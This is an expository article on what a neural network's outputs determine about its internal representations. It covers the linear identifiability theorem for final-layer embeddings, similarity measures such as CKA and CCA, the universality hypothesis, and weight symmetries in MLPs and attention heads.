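# Identifiable outputs and unconstrained hidden layers: what a neural network's behaviour fixes about its internal representations and circuits

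## Layers, representations, circuits and the meaning of "identifiable"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit some data. Its behaviour is easy to observe by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. Between input and output, a modern network computes thousands of intermediate values, and two networks that behave alike may or may not compute them in the same way. Statisticians use the word identifiability for the question of what observable data determine about hidden quantities, and researchers now ask it about the insides of networks. The answer matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs from its weights and intermediate values. If behaviour fixed the interior, the findings from a careful study of one network would apply to every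 other network that behaves the same way. Otherwise, each network may need its own study.

### From input to probabilities

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network as a chain of maps, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where each map is a layer that passes its output to the next. A layer's outputs are its activations, and each coordinate is a unit, or neuron. The middle layers are called hidden because the training data specify inputs and desired outputs but not the values in between.

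Many networks choose from a fixed list of outputs. An image classifier has its classes, and a language model has its tokens, the words and word fragments that can come next in a text. In these networks the chain ends in a standard way. The last hidden computation yields a vector e(x), the output embedding, which many papers call the final-layer or penultimate representation. The last linear map, the unembedding, holds one vector u_y for each possible output y. The inner product u_y · e(x) is the score, or logit, of that output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

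p(y | x) = exp(u_y · e(x)) / Σ_k exp(u_k · e(x))

The logits are a linear function of e(x), and the softmax discards only a constant added to every logit. Computing e(x) from x, however, may take dozens of nonlinear layers. This is why theory has got much further with the output embedding than with the layers before it.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds some structure to the chain. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a token embedding, then a series of blocks, then the unembedding. The token embedding is a lookup table that gives each input token a starting vector; despite the name, it is not the output embedding, which sits at the other end. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms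 the vector at each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h'_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l(h_(l−1)), and then h_l = h'_l + MLP_l(h'_l)

The running vector h is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any block as the token embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added up to that point. After the last block, and usually a final rescaling, the stream is the output embedding.

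The individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinearity such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) singles out the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately.

### Representations, features, circuits and seeds

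A layer's representation of N inputs is the table of its activations on those inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. It describes what the network has computed by that layer, but not how the network computed it.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a single number computed from the input, usually the activation along a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. Its best-known examples are the curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature, though. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The definition has since loosened. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in activation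 space as a feature if it predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour linked to that concept.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a recognisable computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window features in the upper part of its field of view with wheel features in the lower part. In work on transformers, the components are often whole attention heads or MLP layers.

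Training begins from random weights and usually takes the data in random order. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Two runs with the same architecture, dataset and settings but different seeds end with different weights, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of how much the task determines a network's interior. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained one small network on the same algebraic task with 50 different seeds.

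### What "identifiable" means

The textbook definition, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, take from Casella and Berger, concerns an ordinary statistical model with a parameter θ. The parameter is identifiable if different values of θ always give different probability distributions for the data. A model that fails the test fits on two lines:

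y = a · b · x + noise
(a, b) = (2, 3) and (a, b) = (1, 6) both give y = 6x + noise

No amount of data will separate the two settings. The product ab is identifiable, and a and b are not.

A very simple neural network has the same defect. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, consider two linear layers in a row, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged but changes the hidden activations from W₁x to gW₁x. If the rank of W₂W₁ equals the number of hidden units, every other pair of matrices of the same sizes with the same product arises in this way, so behaviour determines the hidden activations up to an unknown invertible linear map. This no longer holds if the network has an extra hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero, because that unit can compute any linear function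 of the input without affecting the output.

Nelson and colleagues define precisely what it means for a representation to be settled except for an unknown map. Their definition compares weight settings that minimise the expected loss, which is the average error over the whole data distribution. The representation is identifiable up to a class of maps G if, for any two such settings with representation functions f and f', some g in G satisfies f = g ∘ f'. It is near-identifiable if some g in G keeps the difference between f and g ∘ f' to at most ε at every input, ignoring a set of inputs with probability zero. The most common classes are the invertible linear maps; the rigid maps, which rotate, reflect or shift a space and so preserve distances; and the signed permutations, which only reorder units and flip their signs.

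The smaller the class G, the stronger the result, and if G is too large the result is trivial. If G contained every one-to-one map, then on any finite set of inputs, any two layers of equal width that keep the inputs distinct would count as the same. The definition also concerns exact minimisers of a loss over unlimited data. Real training falls short of this, so a theorem of this kind applies to two trained networks only if almost equal outputs imply almost equal representations, which must be proved separately.

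It also matters whether a theorem is about the network's weights, its representation at one layer, or its algorithm. The weights are the most ambitious target, since they determine every activation in the network. The function never fixes them completely, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. The theorem about output embeddings has a more modest target, the representation at a single layer, which it fixes up to a linear map. The algorithm is the series of steps by which the network gets from input to output. Knowing one layer's representation does not determine the algorithm, just as a sorted list does not show which sorting method produced it. Theorems about algorithms are also awkward to state, because one must first decide how far two computations may differ and still count as the same.

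### Consistent and correct

Even if every training run produced the same representation, it might not capture the true factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in an image. Nelson and colleagues call consistency across runs statistical identifiability, and recovery of the true factors structural identifiability. The structural notion comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution.

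Regression shows that estimates can be consistent without being correct. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we fit a straight line by least squares. Given enough data, every fit returns the line y = x − 1/6, even though the true relation is a curve. Runs that all recover the true factors, however, must agree with one another. Part of the literature uses consistency and correctness interchangeably, especially work on independent component analysis (ICA), a method for splitting mixed signals into independent sources. Nelson and colleagues trace this to an assumption in most identifiability results for linear ICA that the data come from the model, in which case consistent estimates are also correct. That assumption is strong for neural networks. Agreement between two networks may reflect the world or their shared architecture and dataset.

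### Comparing two representations

We can test identifiability up to a class of maps by finding the best map in the class from one network's layer to another's and measuring how much disagreement remains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) distinguishes measures that align two spaces in this way from measures that compare the internal structure of each. Let X and Y be two layers' representations of the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted.

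Linear regression finds the matrix W that brings XW closest to Y, and the score is the share of Y's variance that XW explains. The score is not symmetric, because X may predict Y better than Y predicts X. Procrustes analysis permits only a rotation or reflection, so stretching counts against the match. Unit matching is more sensitive to the choice of axes, because it pairs each neuron in one layer with a neuron in the other and averages the correlations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a soft version that works for layers of different widths.

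The structural measures need no fitting. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarity matrices K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It is the normalised overlap of the two matrices, ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖), and ranges from 0 to 1. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, builds a table of distances between inputs for each system and correlates the two tables.

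A small calculation shows how far these measures can diverge. Take a layer with two uncorrelated units, a and b, of equal variance. A second network has (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 in their place, which amounts to a rotation and a reflection. A third has 10a and b. Compared with the original layer, they score as follows:

| Measure | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (variance explained) | 1 | 1 |
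| Procrustes (overlap, both layers scaled to unit size) | 1 | 0.77 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Unit matching (mean correlation) | 0.71 | 1 |

All three layers carry the same information, and a linear layer placed after them could undo either change. Klabunde and colleagues recount a dispute over whether such changes should count. Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer can reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA to this field, replied that any two full-rank representations count as equivalent under such a measure when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, and that training is sensitive to linear stretching. Both points seem right. For testing a theorem, it is sensible to use the measure that ignores the same maps as the theorem. For example, a result that holds up to linear maps predicts a high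 regression score but nothing about unit matching.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses "weak alignment" for agreement up to a linear map and "strong alignment" for agreement unit by unit. Plainer names are linear alignment and axis alignment, respectively. According to the paper, neither guarantees a high RSA score.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between real networks, so a figure such as "90 per cent similar" means little unless one knows the measure. Wu and colleagues tested how well each measure distinguished families of vision models that differ in architecture or training method, using 35 models. They scored each measure by the gap between within-family and between-family similarity, in units of the spread. RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and soft unit matching 3.59, while linear regression separated the families less well. A flexible measure can make rather different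 networks look alike. Stricter measures have problems too. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) cites a demonstration by Davari and colleagues that one can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes.

### The universality hypothesis

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, a deliberately speculative claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could catalogue visual features once, in something like a periodic table, and look them up in any model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few especially important models. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate possibilities and called their own evidence anecdotal. They cautioned that correlation doesn't prove two features are the same, since a detector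 for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same images despite being importantly different features.

Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits, so studying one network reveals the family of possible solutions but not which of them another network will use. Barez and colleagues instead define the weak form as shared algorithms and the strong form as shared representations. The earlier distinction suits circuits better, because two networks can use the same general method but implement it with different circuits.

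Universality is about which solutions training tends to find, whereas identifiability depends on every solution that fits the network's behaviour. For example, a thousand different circuits might solve a task equally well, but training might still produce the same one each time. That circuit would be universal but not identifiable, because the behaviour alone would be consistent with any of the thousand. The explanation for why it recurs would have to come from the training procedure.

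That possibility makes the theorem about output embeddings hard to interpret. The theorem covers one layer, yet trained networks often resemble each other in earlier layers as well. Does that resemblance follow from the agreement of their outputs, or does it need a separate explanation? Can two networks with identical behaviour produce that behaviour by different mechanisms?

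## What the theorem about final-layer embeddings proves

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved the theorem for every model that ends in the softmax formula of the previous section. They write f(x) for the output embedding e(x) and g(y) for the unembedding vector u_y, so p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Both vectors have M coordinates. These models include language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, ordinary image classifiers, and several methods that train on unlabelled images.

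Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same M and the same list of outputs, and give every output the same probability on every input. If their unembedding vectors are also varied enough, in a sense made exact below, then there is an invertible M × M matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x. In other words, the output embedding is identifiable up to invertible linear maps.

### The proof

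Choose one output y₀ as a reference. At any input x, the two models agree on the ratio p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x). The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials, which leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) · f′(x)

Each output y gives one equation of this kind, and each equation constrains f′(x) along a single direction. To pin down all M coordinates we need M independent directions. So pick M outputs other than y₀, make their differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and make the second model's differences the columns of L′. The M equations become

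Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

If L and L′ are both invertible, we can solve for the second model's embedding:

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x) = A f(x)

The matrix A depends only on the unembedding vectors, so the same matrix has to work for every input, and there may be millions. Without this requirement the theorem would be trivial, because for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other.

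The same argument with inputs and outputs exchanged shows how the unembeddings are related. Given M inputs with independent embeddings, g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀)), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The result concerns differences because, as Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, adding the same vector to every unembedding raises all the logits at an input by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They also treat final layers that add a constant, or bias, to each logit. In that case, the two embeddings agree up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift.

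### An example with three tokens

Let the embeddings have two dimensions, let the tokens be a, b and c, and choose

A = [3 2; 1 1], which gives A⁻ᵀ = [1 −1; −2 3]

with rows separated by semicolons. Multiplying the first model's embeddings by A and its unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ produces a second model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of input x₁ | (2, 1) | (8, 3) |
| Embedding of input x₂ | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
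| Unembedding of a | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Unembedding of b | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Unembedding of c | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Logits of a, b, c on x₁ | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Logits of a, b, c on x₂ | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |

The logits match because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the inner product: (A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x) · g(y). On x₁, both models assign a probability of about 0.73 to token a.

The proof also gives a way to recover A from the finished models. With c as the reference, the first model's differences are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the second model's are (1, −1) and (−1, 4). Substituting these into (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ gives A = [3 2; 1 1].

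However, the angle between the embeddings of x₁ and x₂ is 63 degrees in the first model and 6 degrees in the second. As with the stretched copy in the previous section, linear regression would give the match a perfect score, but CKA might not. Equal behaviour therefore doesn't fix the angles between output embeddings, even when the two models' embeddings are the same up to a linear map.

### The diversity condition

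Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. M independent differences require at least M + 1 outputs. Language models usually have more than enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its embeddings have on the order of a thousand dimensions. Image classifiers often have too few outputs. A network with ten classes and a 512-dimensional output embedding has at most nine independent differences, so the embedding can vary in at least 503 dimensions without changing any probability.

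Having enough outputs is necessary but not sufficient, as a counterexample in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows. Its first model has two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens with the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first vector from the other two leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. The first coordinate of the embedding f(x) adds the same amount to all three logits, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. Adding a cosine term to that coordinate gives a second model with the same probabilities. But a straight row of embeddings in the first model is wavy in the second, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

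Roeder and colleagues think the condition rarely fails when there are enough outputs, because vectors that start from random weights almost never end up exactly dependent. That seems right, but near-dependence is more of a worry. L is then still invertible, but a tiny change in the logits can correspond to a large change in the embedding.

Later papers state the condition slightly differently and require it of only one of the two models, whose embeddings and unembedding differences must each span all M dimensions. That model's L is then invertible, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x). If L′ were not invertible, the right-hand side would be confined to a smaller subspace, and f(x) could not span the whole space. L′ is therefore invertible too, and the second model also satisfies the diversity condition.

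### Models with embeddings of different sizes

The original theorem requires both models to have the same M, which excludes most pairs of language models people would want to compare. Marconato and colleagues removed both this requirement and the diversity condition.

They keep only the part of the embedding that affects the output. The logit differences f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) form a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. The rank of this table is the number of embedding dimensions that affect the output, which they call the model's effective complexity. Two models with the same probabilities have the same table, and so the same effective complexity, however wide their embeddings are. If a model with 768 dimensions and a model with 1,600 dimensions gave exactly the same probabilities, at most 768 of the larger model's dimensions could affect its outputs. In the counterexample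 with the cosine ripple, the effective complexity is 1.

Two models have the same output distribution if and only if they meet two conditions. The first is that their effective complexities are equal. The second is that, after we project each model's embeddings and unembedding differences onto the subspaces that affect the logits, invertible linear maps take one model's projected vectors to the other's while preserving their inner products. Outside those subspaces, the embeddings can differ in any way.

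Marconato and colleagues used this to explain why the same linear regularities appear in so many language models. In one well-known example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". They proved that two such unembedding differences are parallel, within the subspace that affects the logits, exactly when the log-odds between the first two tokens are a fixed multiple of the log-odds between the other two in every context. This condition depends only on the model's probabilities, so it holds in every model with the same output distribution or in none of them. The full difference vectors can still be parallel in one model and not in another, because their components outside that subspace can vary without changing the logits.

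### When the probabilities are only close

Two trained networks never output exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models follow the predicted relation. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions, one in each representation, that correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the representations and 0 if they are unrelated.

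In a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions, with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean correlation between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a self-supervised image task, the correlation rose with more training, more data and wider networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last layer was much more strongly correlated between models than three earlier layers were. This result is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because the four models have embeddings of different sizes and were not shown to have the same output probabilities.

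Five years later, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic difficulty. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, they showed that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly linear agreement when closeness is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of two models' probabilities for each output, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy, the standard training loss, also minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model.

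The KL divergence weights each output's difference in log-probability by the output's probability, but the proof uses the log-ratios of unlikely outputs just as much as those of likely ones. Two models can therefore have a small KL divergence and very different embeddings. For example, suppose one model gives three outputs the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.002. If the two small probabilities are a thousand times smaller, it falls to about 0.000002, yet the logits of both unlikely outputs, measured relative to the top one, still differ by 2.2 between the models.

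Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a construction. In two dimensions, the first model's unembedding vectors are spokes of equal length ρ around a circle, and the embeddings of each class's inputs cluster near that class's spoke. The second model has the same spokes with the labels in a different order, and each cluster moves with its label. An invertible linear map of the plane can only preserve or reverse the order of the spokes around the circle, so with four or more labels, some reorderings can't be produced by a linear map. Both models still put the same label first on every input, but they rank the remaining labels differently. As ρ grows with the embeddings held fixed, the top label takes nearly all the probability, and the disagreement about the rest adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

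In a simulation of this construction, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. By a corollary, two models trained on data where each input has a single correct label can both come arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

Such a construction proves that dissimilar solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses, which looks like the reordering in the construction. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings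 was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is far from zero. The experiment is therefore evidence that equally good models can have different embeddings, but much weaker evidence that models with nearly identical outputs can. Two-dimensional embeddings also force the ten clusters into a ring, and a wider embedding would leave them more room.

### Distances that do give a guarantee

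A guarantee needs a distance that counts unlikely outputs too. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance. For each output y, they divide each model's log-probability by a scale ψ, the standard deviation across inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). They then measure how much the two models' rescaled values differ as the input varies:

standard deviation over x of [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ]

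They do the same with inputs and outputs exchanged, and add two terms, given a small weight, that compare the scales themselves. The distance is the largest of all these values, so an output with a probability of one in a billion can determine it.

Under conditions slightly stronger than diversity, if this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and about 0.00065 for 768-dimensional ones. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler synthetic task, using twenty seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks had smaller distances and more similar embeddings, with less variation between runs.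 This trend held even where the bound was too loose to guarantee it.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance. Shift each model's logits so that they average zero at every input, and take the root-mean-square distance between the two logit vectors. Call this d. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (M μ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If some direction of the embedding hardly affects the logits, μ is tiny and the guarantee is weak. Lee and Kondor reach a similar conclusion by another route: in their approximate version of the theorem, the error depends on how well conditioned the unembedding matrix is, meaning how evenly it responds to different directions. This is the near-dependence problem again, now with a number attached.

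The 2026 paper also gives a condition under which a small KL divergence is enough. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be no larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of one millionth, the bound would still allow a d² of 23. According to Nielsen and colleagues, one cannot improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

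They tested the difference between the two measures through distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher and others minimised the differences in logits. They used three datasets: a synthetic one with 7 classes; CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of small pictures; and SUB, with 33 classes of synthetic bird images. The table gives the results for students that minimised absolute logit differences. Students that minimised squared differences scored almost the same on these two measures.

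| Dataset | Student minimised | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit differences | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the teacher's embedding also encoded attributes such as the colour of a bird's crest. A linear classifier identified the right attribute 92 per cent of the time from the teacher's embedding, 75 per cent from the logit-trained student's and 6 per cent from the KL-trained student's. Guessing would be right 3 per cent of the time. The KL-trained student was nevertheless slightly better than the teacher at naming the bird.

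These are large gaps between networks of equal accuracy. Part of the gap may be due to easier optimisation rather than the choice of measure, because on the synthetic data and SUB the logit-trained students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the comparison on language models, where the diversity condition is most likely to hold. They acknowledge that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. The KL bound is too weak to explain that similarity, so they suggest that something else contributes to it, perhaps the early dynamics of training.

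### What a real pair of models must satisfy

The exact conclusion f′(x) = A f(x) requires three things of a pair of models:

- They give equal probabilities to all outputs, including very unlikely ones, on all the inputs in question. Equal accuracy is not enough, since networks can choose the same answers with different logits. Once A is fixed, the proof works one input at a time, so if two models agree on ordinary text but not on some unusual prompts, the linear relation holds for the ordinary text and may fail for the rest.
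- At least one of them satisfies the diversity condition. Without it, the conclusion covers only the part of the embedding that affects the logits.
- Each ends in a linear or affine map followed by a softmax, over the same list of outputs. Language models that divide text into different tokens fall outside the theorem, although Marconato and colleagues expect a version of it to hold for the tokens they share.

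Training two language models on the same data doesn't guarantee that they meet the first condition. They would match each other if both matched the data distribution perfectly, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why they can't be relied on to do so. An embedding of fixed size limits which distributions a model can represent, and a softmax gives every sequence of tokens nonzero probability, whereas many sequences never occur in real text. Large language models trained on similar data may well have similar output distributions, but the approximate theorems require agreement on unlikely outputs, which cross-entropy training enforces least.

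Even if a pair of models met every condition, the theorem would not constrain their earlier layers. The function f enters the proof in the log-ratio equation, as the vector f(x) in an inner product with a difference of unembedding vectors. The proof treats f(x) only as a list of M numbers assigned to the input x and never uses how the network computed them. It would still hold if all the layers below the output embedding were replaced with a lookup table that stores f(x) for each input. The theorem can therefore compare networks with different architectures and any number of hidden layers. For the same reason, Lee and Kondor's statement that behaviourally equivalent language models have "hidden representations" related by an affine map applies only to the representation just before the final map. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open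 problem.

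## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

The theorem about output embeddings leaves the hidden layers free, but it does not show how they could differ between two networks with the same outputs. The clearest examples come from parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues write one as an operation g on the weights θ such that

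f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x

Two networks that differ only by such a change produce identical output probabilities, so no test of their behaviour can reveal a difference between their hidden activations. Some papers call these changes gauge symmetries, a term from particle physics for redundancy in a mathematical description.

### Feed-forward networks

Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂σ(W₁x), where the nonlinearity σ acts on each unit separately. Two linear layers allowed us to replace W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ for any invertible matrix g. Here g must also pass through the nonlinearity, which means that σ(gz) = gσ(z) for every z. The choice of σ determines which matrices pass through:

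- Permutation matrices, which reorder the units, pass through any σ that treats all units alike.
- Sign flips pass through tanh, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).
- Positive rescalings pass through ReLU, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c above zero.

As a numerical check, suppose the two hidden units receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and have outgoing weights 3 and 2. On the input (2, 1), they receive 3 and 1.

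| Change | Hidden activations | Outgoing weights | Output | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, original | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 11 | |
| ReLU, units reordered | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 11 | Relabelling |
| ReLU, first unit scaled by 10 | 30, 1 | 0.3, 2 | 11 | Change of geometry |
| tanh, original | 0.995, 0.762 | 3, 2 | 4.508 | |
| tanh, first unit's sign flipped | −0.995, 0.762 | −3, 2 | 4.508 | Relabelling with a sign |

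A deeper network allows these changes separately at each hidden layer. A tanh layer with ten units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ sign patterns, which combine to give about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings. A ReLU layer has infinitely many, because rescaling is continuous.

Redundant units allow further changes. Suppose the ReLU network has two copies of its first unit, with outgoing weights 5 and −2. These weights affect the output only through their sum, so the output on (2, 1) is still 5·3 − 2·3 + 2·1 = 11. Moving outgoing weight from one copy to the other doesn't change the hidden activations. But once a copy's outgoing weight reaches zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. It can become a copy of the second unit, for instance, which changes the activations from (3, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 1) and so changes the layer's geometry.

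Units can also cancel as a group without any two of them being copies. For ReLU, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so for any vectors a and b,

σ(a·x) − σ(−a·x) + σ(b·x) − σ(−b·x) − σ((a+b)·x) + σ(−(a+b)·x) = a·x + b·x − (a+b)·x = 0

On the input (2, 1), choosing a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) gives the six units activations of 2, 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Choosing a = (0, 5) and b = (1, −4) gives 5, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 0. Both sets sum to zero with the signs above, so the geometry of the units' activations can change drastically while the network's function stays fixed. Deleting all six units would not change the network's output, although deleting just one generally would.

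Reordering, sign flips and rescaling are possible with any weights, but the two changes just described require a network with redundant units. The next section covers whether any other changes leave the function unchanged.

### Attention heads and MLPs

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. The inner product of one position's query with another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. The head then averages the values with these attention weights and writes the result back to the stream through an output matrix. With vectors written as rows, any invertible matrix M gives two symmetries:

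W_Q → W_Q M and W_K → W_K M⁻ᵀ
W_V → W_V M and W_O → M⁻¹ W_O

Each head can use one M for its query-key pair and a different one for its value-output pair. Take M = [2 1; 0 1], a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1), whose inner product is 5. The new query is (2, 3) and the new key is (1, 1), and their inner product is still 5. If the same M is applied to a value (1, 2), it becomes (2, 3), and M⁻¹ in the output projection turns it back into (1, 2). Averaging values over positions is linear, so M⁻¹ still cancels M afterwards. These changes alter the geometry of the queries, keys and values but leave the attention weights and the head's output exactly the same.

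François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose describing each head by the products that these weight changes leave unchanged, W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O in the notation used here. They allow only rotations and reflections of queries and keys, because they apply the same matrix to both. Applying M to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys allows any invertible M.

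In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates what share of the query and key weights is redundant in this way. If H heads divide the width of the stream equally, the share is 1/(2H), which is half for a single head and about 4 per cent for twelve. Many current models have less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between tokens. The matrix M now cancels only if it commutes with these turns. In the example above, a quarter turn of the query changes the original score from 5 to −5, but the transformed pair's score from 5 to −1.

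Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that RoPE restricts the query-key freedom to matrices that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. In a head with 128 dimensions, this cuts the freedom from 16,384 numbers to 128. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the same count and adds that the freedom is larger if RoPE rotates two pairs at the same speed. RoPE does not reduce the value-output freedom, although query heads that share one set of keys and values must also share one change to the values, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out.

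Swapping whole heads also leaves the network's function unchanged, because the attention layer adds up their outputs and the order doesn't affect the sum. The swap only changes how the heads are numbered, so head 7 in one model has no special relation to head 7 in another, with or without RoPE.

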